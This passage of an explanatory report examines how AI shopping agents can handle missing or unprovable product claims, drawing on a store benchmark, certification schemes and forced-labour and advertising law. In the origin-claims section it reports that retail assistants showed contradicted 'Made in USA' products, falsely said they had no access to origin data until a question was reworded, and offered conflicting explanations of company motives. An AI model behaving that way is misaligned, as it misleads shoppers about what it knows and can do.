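score = 100 × L ÷ C

lower bound = 100 × L

upper bound = 100 × (L + 1 − C)

The lower bound is the score if every unread test failed, and the upper bound is the score if every one passed. For the hotel, C is 0.15 and L is 0.075, so the bounds are 7.5 and 92.5. For the subscription service, C is 0.90 and L is 0.45, so the bounds are 45 and 55. The bounds assume nothing about how likely the unread tests were to pass, so they aren't margins of error.

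An agent that ranks products by how many of the user's conditions they meet has the same problem. Suppose the user has ten equally important conditions. For one shirt, the agent can check only one condition, which the shirt meets, so it scores 100, with a lower bound of 10 and an upper bound of 100. For another, the agent can check all ten, and the shirt meets nine, so its score and both bounds are 90. The plain score ranks the first shirt higher. Ranking by the lower bound ranks the second shirt higher, and amounts to default-to-exclude because it counts every unknown as a failure. Ranking by the upper bound amounts to default-to-accept because it counts every unknown as met.

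### The full price at 330 stores

In a larger test, the researchers used fixed rules to read the pages of 330 stores, nearly all of them retailers selling in the US and Canada. The order was for one item, delivered to a New York ZIP code within 10 days and returnable within 14 days, for no more than 25% above the displayed price.

Of the 330 stores, only 18 stated enough to work out the full price. Another 178 didn't, and the problem was tax at 137 of them and shipping at 41. The rules gave no result for the remaining 134. An agent that applied default-to-exclude to the published total would have been left with only the 18 stores.

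A real agent could do much better than that, because the rules didn't include looking up tax rates, even when a page said tax would apply. No US sales tax comes close to 25%, so an agent with a table of local rates could have settled the budget condition at many of the 137 stores. It doesn't need the exact rate. If it knows that local tax is at most 10%, it can work out that a $30 shirt with free delivery costs at most $33, which fits a $35 budget. The researchers also never opened a cart or checkout page, where an agent would normally see the total before paying.

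The tax problem is also partly American. European consumer authorities checked 356 online sellers of second-hand goods and found that only 2% failed to give the total price including taxes, according to European Consumer Centre Poland. The authorities were checking for legal breaches, not trying to place orders, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that stores publish a full price where doing so is legally required and customary.

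In the 330-store test, 8,676 checks ended without a result, not counting the tests of access itself. In 62% of these the software couldn't read the page, in 16% it never found a page to read, and in 22% it read the page but couldn't interpret it with its rules. A product table that showed all of these as empty cells would suggest that sellers left out information they may well have published.

Retail sites are harder than average for automated software to access. The researchers tested the home pages of 555 companies with two programs that identified themselves, a simple page fetcher and an automated browser. Neither program could read the page at 19% of all the sites, 29% of the retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites. Three of the four stores in the smaller test also blocked both programs from their offer pages, but allowed an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person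 present. The sessions differed in other ways too, so the programs may have been blocked for some reason other than identifying themselves. An agent that can't read a page may still be able to get the answer by asking the user to open it.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The figure of 18 is more likely to be too low than too high. A second AI model checked 192 of the rules' verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, and agreed with 62% of them. It agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures. Where the rules flagged conflicting terms, it agreed just 28% of the time, often because the rules counted two clauses of one policy as two policies. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of verdict, so 62% isn't the accuracy of the whole test, and no person has reviewed the disagreements.

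A single AI assistant rated all four detailed assessments, and it had also helped write the scoring rules and collect the evidence. Another rater might have decided that the airline's refund terms were clear. When the researchers repeated most of the 330-store test a day later, only 1.5% of the results changed. This consistency doesn't rule out errors, because a rule that misclassifies a policy will usually do so again.

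De Valois-Franklin and colleagues work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and one of its business partners supplied 240 of the 330 stores. They also have no data on whether the gaps they found lead to failed purchases or disputes. Their results are good evidence that the pages an agent can read often omit ordinary terms, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

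### "Made in USA" claims that the listing contradicts

In the benchmark, a seller's clear statement counts as true. Meyer and Harris (2026), in *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, looked for statements that the same listing contradicts. They questioned Amazon's and Walmart's shopping assistants, Alexa for Shopping and Sparky, about products with "Made in USA" in the title or listing but another country, or "imported", given as the origin.

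Both assistants could find such contradictions when asked. But they kept recommending or displaying the products, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle 'Made in USA' claims*. In one case, Alexa acknowledged that a comparison chart had wrongly labelled a batch of T-shirts as US-made, PPC Land reports.

Wording made a large difference to how shopping assistants handled questions about origin. Baratta (2026) reports that Alexa said it had no access to that information when asked for fly-fishing reels "Made in the USA", but produced a list when the request said "in USA". Meyer and Harris found that Amazon's assistant answered equivalent questions about products made in China. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute saw the same pattern with Alexa. Sparky refused to judge the origin claims in the reporters' shopping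 cart, but ranked the same products by confidence after they reworded the request.

*Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026) quotes Meyer and Harris, who found "dozens" of mislabelled products and said that only a lack of time kept them from finding more. In March 2026, the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising reported that its investigations had uncovered hundreds of false or deceptive origin claims on Walmart's site. These counts show that false claims are easy to find on these sites, but not what share of "Made in USA" claims is false, which an agent needs to apply Bayes' rule.

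The evidence about motive is weaker. Meyer and Harris argue that the companies chose not to act, and cite the assistants' own explanations, including a response from Sparky that described the failure to flag doubtful claims as "a business calculation, not a legal justification". But a language model can produce a plausible reason for a company's policy without any information about how the company decided on it. The Journal's reporters got a different explanation from Sparky, that any earlier refusal had been "overly cautious". Amazon told the Journal that it doesn't intentionally withhold country-of-origin information, and that it displays this on product pages when it has it.

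An agent that works for the user can make the same comparison itself by reading the title, the description and the origin field, and treating the attribute as indeterminate if they disagree. In the cotton example, 28 of the 49 sellers who claimed "organic" were telling the truth. If a third of the other 21 contradicted themselves somewhere in the listing, removing those seven would raise the chance that a remaining claim is true from 57% to 67%, as much as a "yes" from the seller would. A dishonest seller whose listing is consistent will still pass.

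When a store assistant replies "I don't have access to that information", the agent should treat the attribute as unknown and either reword the question or read the product page.

### Counts of unsupported environmental claims

The European Commission's *Screening of websites for ‘greenwashing’* (2021) reports on a European sweep of environmental claims in November 2020. According to the Norwegian consumer authority Forbrukertilsynet, the seller provided no easily accessible evidence for the claim in 59% of cases. In 37%, the claim included vague words such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly", and in 42%, officials had reason to think the claim might be false or deceptive.

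The first and last of these percentages measure different things. A claim can be true even though the seller publishes no evidence for it, as shirt B's may be. Dawn reported that the officials examined 344 claims that already seemed dubious, so the sample wasn't typical. An agent that used 42% as the chance that any environmental claim is false would be too suspicious.

The later sweep started from a set of 356 second-hand sellers rather than from suspicious claims. About a third of the sellers made environmental claims. Of these claims, 20% lacked sufficient support and 28% were clearly false, deceptive or likely to be unfair, according to European Consumer Centre Poland. A developer still lacks the two rates that matter most for shirt B: how often sellers of organic cotton write "organic", and how often sellers of ordinary cotton do. Sellers' habits may also be changing, because new EU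 rules on such claims have applied since September 27, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Some claims, such as discounts, are easier to test. Ireland's consumer watchdog, CCPC (2026), announced that European authorities had checked more than 300 online retailers during the Black Friday sales and found that one in three displayed discounts incorrectly. An agent that has recorded a product's price for a few months can check a "40% off" label on its own, but it can't find out where the cotton came from by monitoring the page.

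### What each remedy can prove

When the agent can't confirm an attribute from the page, it needs evidence from another source. The table compares the main sources, using the organic cotton claim as a test case.

| Remedy | What it can prove | Would it settle "organic"? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the seller | What the seller says | Only if the answer includes something to check | Available now |
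| Certificate in a register | That a certifier approved a company or a batch of goods | Yes, if it covers this shirt and the certifier is reliable | Available for some attributes |
| Digital product passport | What somebody recorded about the product | Only if an outsider checked the entry | Being introduced in the EU by product group |
| Paid product data | Depends on who supplies it | Only if the supplier can inspect the source | Mostly a proposal |
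| Signed offer | That the seller made the offer | No | Standards exist, but use is limited |
| Independent record of the page | What the store displayed, and when | No | Possible, but not a routine part of shopping |
| Return right or warranty | Nothing directly, but it can compensate the buyer | No | Available now |

### Asking for something the agent can check

The agent learns more if it asks the seller for a document. In the earlier example, a plain "yes, it's organic" raised the chance that the shirt was organic from 57% to only 67%, too little to change what the agent bought. Suppose the agent instead asks each of the 49 sellers for a certificate that covers the shirt. Of the 28 honest sellers, 14 send one. Of the other 21, one sends a forgery good enough to pass. The chance that a shirt is organic is then 93% with a certificate and 41% without one.

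The user who would lose $32 on a shirt of ordinary cotton has a threshold of 80%. Since 93% is above that, the agent can buy the cheaper shirt. The question is worth about $1.63 to this user on average. It's worth nothing to the user who would lose $2, because that user's threshold is 20% and even 41% is above it.

Some sellers won't answer an agent's questions. European Consumer Centre Poland reports that after a 2025 sweep of childcare products, European authorities sent online marketplaces 252 orders and other requests and received replies to 79%. A small shirt seller has less reason to answer a buying agent than these large platforms had to answer regulators, at least until agents account for a good share of the seller's sales.

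### Certificates, directories and passports

An agent has to read a certificate carefully, because a valid one may cover less than it seems to. The Global Organic Textile Standard, a widely used scheme, has two main kinds of certificate. A scope certificate shows that a company has passed inspection and may process certified goods. A transaction certificate covers a specific shipment. A company with a scope certificate can also sell ordinary cotton shirts, so finding the maker in a register doesn't prove that a particular shirt is organic. Transaction certificates normally pass between businesses, so the agent may have to ask the seller for one.

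Some lists look like registers but involve no inspection. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, publishes a directory of more than 1,000 US makers. In a note under the article by Adams, the group says it relies on the companies for accurate information and doesn't review individual products for compliance. A listing there only repeats the maker's claim. Before an agent counts any list as proof, the agent's developer should find out who checked the entries and what would get a company removed.

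A digital product passport is an electronic record linked to a product, often through a code on the label, that lists details such as its materials and origin. A 2024 EU law provides for compulsory passports, introduced one product group at a time, but an agent can't yet expect to find one for a T-shirt. Passports should help most with missing and unobserved attributes, because they give the seller a field to fill in and the agent a standard place to read it. They help less with unverifiable claims, because "organic" in a passport may still be only the maker's word. The entry is more useful if it links to something the agent can check, such as a certificate for that batch.

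### Paying for evidence

*Paying to Know* proposes that agents make small payments to buy product information one fact at a time. Before putting money towards a used car's inspection, the agent would pay £0.25 for a summary of the service history and then £1.50 for invoices and measurements. If any step revealed an unpaid loan on the car, the agent would stop. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, it would spend only pennies, including £0.05 for a certificate of the belt's materials and origin.

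At such prices, checking a T-shirt would often be worthwhile. Even the user who would lose only $2 gains 86 cents on average from a perfect check of shirt B. But these prices are only illustrative, and there is no such market. Some payment systems can handle such small sums, though few sellers support them so far.

Information that someone has paid for can still be false. The proposal has reviewers stake their reputation, which suffers when later events prove a review wrong. That could work for a claim that a belt is durable, since the belt may snap, but later events seldom disprove a claim that cotton is organic, so a careless reviewer could keep a perfect record for years.

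The agent should also consider who is charging for information. An inspector has to cover the cost of a visit, but a seller who already has a valid certificate can show it for free and usually gains by doing so. If a seller wants payment just to reveal a certificate number, the agent has some reason to suspect that the certificate is unimpressive.

### Signatures, page records and what they leave open

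The benchmark ranks the agent's own record of a page as the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the agent reports having seen the terms. A seller's signature on an offer ranks higher. An independent witness's record of the page and a receipt from a payment or delivery company both rank above the signature, but neither outranks the other because they prove different things.

At all four stores in the detailed test, every term that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could settle rested on the lowest grade of evidence. They saw no signed offer before the point of purchase. Google's payment protocol requires the merchant to sign the checkout, but only some stores have adopted it. Even at those stores, the signature may not help confirm that the cotton is organic, because a signed cart that lists "T-shirt, white, medium, $22" contains no claim about fibre. To hold the seller to "organic",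 an agent has to get the word into the signed text.

If the signed text included that word and a journalist or regulator later traced the cotton to an ordinary farm, the user would have good evidence for a refund. But the signature doesn't make such an investigation more likely, so before the purchase the agent should give a signed claim only slightly more weight than an unsigned one.

### Returns and warranties

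A return right lowers the acceptance threshold for faults the user will notice. Suppose the agent doubts that shirt B will keep its shape, and the user would be $20 worse off than with shirt A if it doesn't. With the usual $8 saving, the agent needs to be at least 71% sure that shirt B will keep its shape. If the user can return it for a full refund and buy shirt A instead, and values the trouble of doing so at $4, the threshold falls to 33%.

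A generous return policy doesn't change how much evidence the agent needs that a shirt is organic cotton, because the user never finds out if it isn't and so doesn't know to return it. A developer therefore shouldn't lower the evidence standard for every attribute just because a store has generous returns.

Even where a return right helps, the agent may not learn of it from the store. European Consumer Centre Poland reports that in the European sweep of second-hand sellers, 40% didn't clearly explain the buyer's right to withdraw from the purchase, and 57% didn't respect the minimum one-year guarantee. An agent that read only the listing could miss the user's right to withdraw or rely on a guarantee that the seller may not respect.

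An ordinary warranty doesn't help with organic cotton either, because the user can't tell whether the cotton is organic. A seller of organic shirts could instead tie the warranty to an event that the agent can observe. For example, it could promise a refund if the certifier withdraws the shirt's certificate within two years. The agent could then watch the certifier's register and request the refund for the user. The warranty would pay out only for false claims that the certifier discovers, but users could not have discovered these themselves.

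## Legal rules that presume for or against an unproven claim

Governments also have to decide, in writing, what happens when nobody can show how a product was made. Their laws separate two rules that an agent's policy usually mixes together. The burden of proof determines who loses if there is no evidence, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence it takes to change that result.

| Rule | Result if there is no evidence | What it takes to change the result | Status in December 2026 |
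|---|---|---|---|
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Customs keeps covered goods out | Clear and convincing evidence from the importer | In force since June 2022 |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | The company can't sell the product | Records that show at most a negligible risk | Due to apply from December 30, 2026 |
| EU Forced Labour Regulation | The product stays on sale | Proof of forced labour from the authorities | Applies from December 2027 |
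| US advertising substantiation doctrine | The seller can sell the product but can't make the claim | A reasonable basis for the claim | In force |
| EU Directive 2024/825 on environmental claims | The seller can sell the product but can't make the claim | Depends on the claim, such as certification for a label | Has applied since September 27, 2026 |

The US forced-labour act and the deforestation rule work like a default-to-exclude policy, while the EU Forced Labour Regulation works like a default-to-accept policy. The two advertising rules treat making an unsupported claim more harshly than making no claim.

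### Imports that customs presumes involve forced labour

US law has banned imports made with forced labour for nearly a century, but officials hardly enforced the ban, according to NOTUS's *Congress Tried to Address Forced Labor*. Until 2015, importers could bring in such goods if US producers couldn't meet demand.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–78* (2021), the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, changed the default for one region. Customs officers must presume that the ban on importing goods made with forced labor covers anything produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or by a company on an official list. The US government accuses China of forcing Uyghurs and other minorities there to work. Cotton and clothing are among the act's enforcement priorities, so it affects some T-shirts.

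An importer can overcome the presumption by following the official guidance, answering all of customs' questions, and giving "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. Customs officials have said this standard is higher than the ordinary civil one, but JD Supra noted that their guidance didn't define it. If it means a probability of 75% to 80%, as some legal scholars suggest, the act treats letting in a forced-labour shipment as three to four times as bad as blocking a clean one.

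The presumption takes effect before a company has proved anything either way. On October 28, 2026, the government added the Chinese genetics company BGI Group and two affiliates to the list, bringing it to 190 entries. The presumption applied to their goods from the next day, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that BGI denied using any forced labour.

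The evidence can be very hard to assemble. DLA Piper's *CBP enforcement of the new UFLPA restrictions* (2022) describes records as detailed as each worker's wages and output. According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the latest customs guidance, a gap for a single supplier can undermine a whole request. If a shirt has ten suppliers, and each independently has a 95% chance of producing complete records, the chance that all ten will is about 60%. An importer can therefore fail even if everyone in the supply chain behaved well.

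By March 2024, several importers had tried to overcome the presumption, but customs had not admitted any of their goods on that basis. A customs official quoted by International Trade Today (2024) said that at least one company could have met the standard but withdrew because success would have led to a public report on its evidence. A buying agent that accepted only published proof would lose some honest sellers for the same reason. A certifier can avoid this by inspecting private records and publishing only the result.

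### How importers get shipments released

Importers usually argue instead that the act doesn't apply to their goods, because nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company. About six months after the act took effect, customs had released roughly 300 shipments, all on this basis, according to The Dispatch's *The Big Oversight Flaw for the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. Trade lawyers told NOTUS that the standard of proof in these reviews is lower than the act's.

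The reviews check where the materials came from instead of whether anyone in the supply chain was forced to work, which is nearly impossible to establish. An agent can do the same for a user who objects to forced labour by asking the seller where the cotton was grown and spun. Origin is an imperfect test because forced labour also occurs outside Xinjiang, and some of the Chinese schemes send workers out of the region.

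Sellers can also fake supply-chain evidence. Robert Kossick, a trade lawyer, told NOTUS that supply-chain maps are "one of the easiest things in the world to manipulate", and that some clients' foreign partners had offered to make up evidence. Customs can check some origin claims with isotopic testing, which compares chemical traces in a material with those typical of a growing region. A buying agent can't run these tests, but it could give more weight to certifiers that do.

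By late 2024, customs had stopped 9,791 shipments under the act, released 4,573 of them (47%) and refused 3,976 (41%). The release rate then seems to have fallen sharply. In the year to September 2025, customs stopped about 7,325 shipments and released only about 6.5%, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). Officials may not have become stricter, because the mix of goods was also changing, with car and aircraft parts among the fastest-growing categories. Customs also revised its definitions in January 2026, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

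Figures from August 2025 suggest that small shipments are more likely to be refused. By then customs had stopped more than 16,700 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion, and refused more than 10,000 of them, worth almost $900 million, according to RTTNews' *US Bans Chinese Goods Made With Forced Labor*. (RTTNews attributes these totals to 2025 alone, but the Department of Homeland Security's *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025) gives similar figures for the whole period since June 2022.) The refused shipments were worth less than $90,000 each on average, and the other stopped shipments more than $400,000. Different kinds of goods may account for some of this gap, but importers also have less reason to pay for the records when a shipment is small.

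More recently, customs seems to have stopped fewer goods. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that customs flagged goods worth $69 million in the last three months of 2025, compared with an average of about $270 million a quarter since the act took effect. Importers may have found cleaner suppliers, or customs may have been checking less. In August 2026, the law firm Covington expected enforcement to pick up again, partly because the government had just added 43 companies to the list (*DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape*, 2026).

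### Is the presumption fair?

The best argument for the presumption is that the accuser can't get the evidence. In a September letter (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026), members of Congress from both parties argued that the presumption is necessary because nobody can carry out independent, trustworthy audits in China. If customs had to prove each case, it would rarely win. Importers can at least choose their suppliers and require access to records in their contracts.

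The lack of audits is also an argument against the presumption, because an honest factory in Xinjiang has no way to prove that it is honest. Companies that say the act doesn't cover them can also struggle to get a hearing. Camel Energy, a battery importer, alleges that customs excluded two of its shipments on suspicion, gave no evidence, and let its protests fail by default after months without a decision, according to Mondaq's *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion of Camel Energy's Battery Imports*. Camel Energy's parent company is on the official list and is challenging the listing in court.

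Keeping goods out of one country also doesn't stop anyone from making them. Importers can send blocked goods elsewhere, and NOTUS reports that some have done so. The members of Congress cite a large expansion of Xinjiang's textile exports, and warn that more of these goods may reach the US through other countries. A buying agent's exclusions have the same limit, because another shopper may buy the forced-labour cotton shirt that the agent rejects. A user who wants to reduce forced labour might do more good by choosing a supplier with decent conditions than by avoiding every supplier with missing information.

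### Europe's requirement for records before sale

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, along with many products made from them. Cotton isn't on the list. Before selling coffee, a company that brings it into the EU must:

1. collect information about it, including the coordinates of the land where it grew;
2. assess the risk that growers cleared forest there after 2020 or broke local laws;
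3. reduce any risk that is more than negligible, or not sell the coffee;
4. file a statement that it has done this.

If all the coffee comes from countries that the EU classes as low-risk, the company can skip the second and third steps unless it learns of a problem. The burden is on the company, as in the US act, but here it applies to all seven commodities, wherever they come from. Officials then check a sample of companies.

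Lawmakers have struggled to put this default into practice. The rule was due to apply at the end of 2024, but they have postponed it twice, by a year each time. According to Mercer (2026), in *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*, it is now due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from December 30, 2026, and to most small ones from June 30, 2027. Revisions have also reduced the paperwork. SCS Global Services' *EUDR 2026* puts the fall in compliance costs at 75%, though SCS sells certification, so it has an interest in persuading companies to go ahead with compliance.

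The later date may not help small growers much. Mercer points out that a large European buyer can ask a small foreign producer for records as soon as the buyer's own deadline arrives. A grower with two hectares may have no map of the plot, even if they have never cleared any forest. Reuters reported in December 2023 that European coffee companies had already begun buying less from small farmers in Africa, a year before the rule was first due to apply. The report relied on industry sources, so it shows that this happened but not how many growers lost sales.

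Supporters can reply that buyers had little reason to pay for maps without a requirement, and that the records become cheaper once everyone needs them. But growers who drop out before the price falls bear much of the cost.

The regulation will also change what a buying agent should infer when a listing doesn't mention deforestation. A large company selling coffee in the EU in 2027 should already have filed a statement, so the omission will be less worrying than it was before the rule applied. The agent shouldn't assume the same about cotton, or about coffee sold before the rule applies.

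### When the authorities have to prove the violation

The EU Forced Labour Regulation bans products made with forced labour anywhere in the world, but national authorities or the European Commission must prove the violation. They first need a well-founded suspicion, and they question the company before opening a full investigation. The company can keep selling the product unless they decide against it.

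This protects honest companies with incomplete records, including small ones, and lets officials concentrate on the worst cases. The drawback is that investigators may be unable to get into a factory. The regulation partly deals with this by letting authorities decide on the facts available if a company refuses to answer or gives misleading information. Silence can therefore count against a company, but only after officials have asked it for information.

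A buying agent that counts an unanswered question more heavily than a blank follows a similar rule. But a European authority can demand documents and fine a company that ignores its decision, while a seller who ignores an agent loses only one sale. The European rule doesn't apply until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

### Sellers who must support what they say

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If the FTC brings a case, the seller has to show what evidence it relied on, and the FTC has to show that this evidence wasn't enough. A seller who had no evidence when the advertisement ran has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true. If shirt B's seller wrote "organic cotton" without any records from its supplier, it would be at legal risk even if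 the cotton was organic.

The amount of evidence the FTC requires depends on the type of product and claim, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. The FTC has used these factors since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. Apart from expert opinion, they are roughly the same quantities that determine an agent's threshold for accepting a claim and the value of checking it.

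The FTC's Green Guides explain how the agency applies the law to environmental claims. The 2012 edition warns sellers against broad terms such as "eco-friendly" because shoppers may think they promise more than anyone could prove. It gives no specific guidance on "organic", so an unsupported claim that cotton is organic falls under the general rule.

EU Directive 2024/825 bars sellers from making a generic environmental claim unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bars them from displaying a sustainability label unless it comes from a public authority or a certification scheme with independent checks. "Organic cotton" is probably too specific to count as a generic claim. But under an older EU directive, authorities can demand evidence for any factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the seller doesn't provide enough.

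These rules put the burden of proof on whoever chose to make the claim, who should know why it is true. A seller who can't afford to prove a claim can drop it and still sell the product, so this burden is much lighter than an import ban. The main objection is that the rules remove some true claims along with the false ones.

### Why these rules do little about silence

A seller can comply with an advertising rule by making no claim. Laws do require sellers to disclose certain facts, such as a garment's fibre content, and both US and EU law can treat omitting an important fact as misleading. But they don't generally require a seller to state how its cotton was grown.

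In 1984, the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. The company hadn't warned owners effectively. The FTC found this unfair because the injuries were serious, but it declined to call the silence deceptive because buyers may have mistaken beliefs about any number of facts, and no seller could correct them all.

In the earlier example of 100 shirt sellers, 28 of the 40 organic sellers and 21 of the 60 others claim "organic". Suppose better enforcement stops 16 of the false claimants from making the claim, but also leads seven honest sellers who lack records to drop it.

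| | Before enforcement | After enforcement | After enforcement, if no honest seller goes quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 28 | 21 | 28 |
| False claims | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of organic cotton with a claim | 57% | 81% | 85% |
| Chance of organic cotton with silence | 24% | 26% | 18% |

For the user who would lose $32 on ordinary cotton, the claim now passes the 80% threshold, so the agent could buy shirt B without a certificate. The agent can infer about as little from a seller's silence as before. If it excludes silent sellers, it now misses 19 organic shirts instead of 12.

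Researchers can't easily measure how often honest sellers hold back claims, because it is hard to count claims that nobody made. Some of the best evidence comes from breakfast cereal advertising. Until the mid-1980s, US rules discouraged cereal makers from advertising a link between fibre and a lower risk of cancer, although researchers had already published evidence for one. In *Information, Advertising and Health Choices* (1990), Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios found that people ate more high-fibre cereal once companies began to advertise the link, which suggests that shoppers had been missing useful information.

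The evidence is weaker for environmental claims. South Pole, a company that sells climate services, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that about a quarter of those with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. Those were company targets, not product claims, and fear of regulators is only one possible reason for not publicising them.

### What a buying agent can borrow

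Under the US act, customs presumes forced labour only where the government already has evidence about a region or company, not whenever a supplier's record has a gap. A developer could likewise have the agent exclude products with unproven claims by default only for attributes and product types with a known record of false claims, and let it use probabilities elsewhere.

An agent has two advantages over a regulator. The FTC can't make sellers disclose every fact that might matter to some buyer, but an agent knows the few facts that matter to its user and can ask about those. An agent can also decide how to treat shirt B's claim separately for each user, while a regulator has to allow or forbid the claim for everyone.

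A buying agent that adopts a legal presumption doesn't automatically give sellers the protections that accompany it in law. When US customs suspects a link to Xinjiang and detains a shipment, the importer gets a notice and has 30 days to respond. If customs determines that there is a link, it excludes the goods and the importer has 180 days to protest. An importer whose protest fails can go to court. A seller excluded by a buying agent usually gets no notice. It sees only low sales and can't tell whether the cause was the price, the photographs or an empty field for fibre origin.

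An individual shopper doesn't owe a shop an explanation for not buying, and an agent that works for one person arguably doesn't either. But if millions of people use the same agent, its evidence standard determines which sellers can reach much of the market. Its developer could publish the standard, let sellers look up which attributes the agent couldn't confirm, and accept new evidence. This would also show dishonest sellers what to fake, so it works best when the agent can check the evidence with someone other than the seller.

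Appeals also help the institution find its mistakes. If courts keep overturning a customs office's decisions, its managers know something is wrong. An agent's developer gets no such warning, because a seller who never learns of an exclusion can't complain about it, and a user never sees the shirt the agent left out. The developer would have to look for these errors, for example by tracing the cotton in a random sample of rejected shirts.
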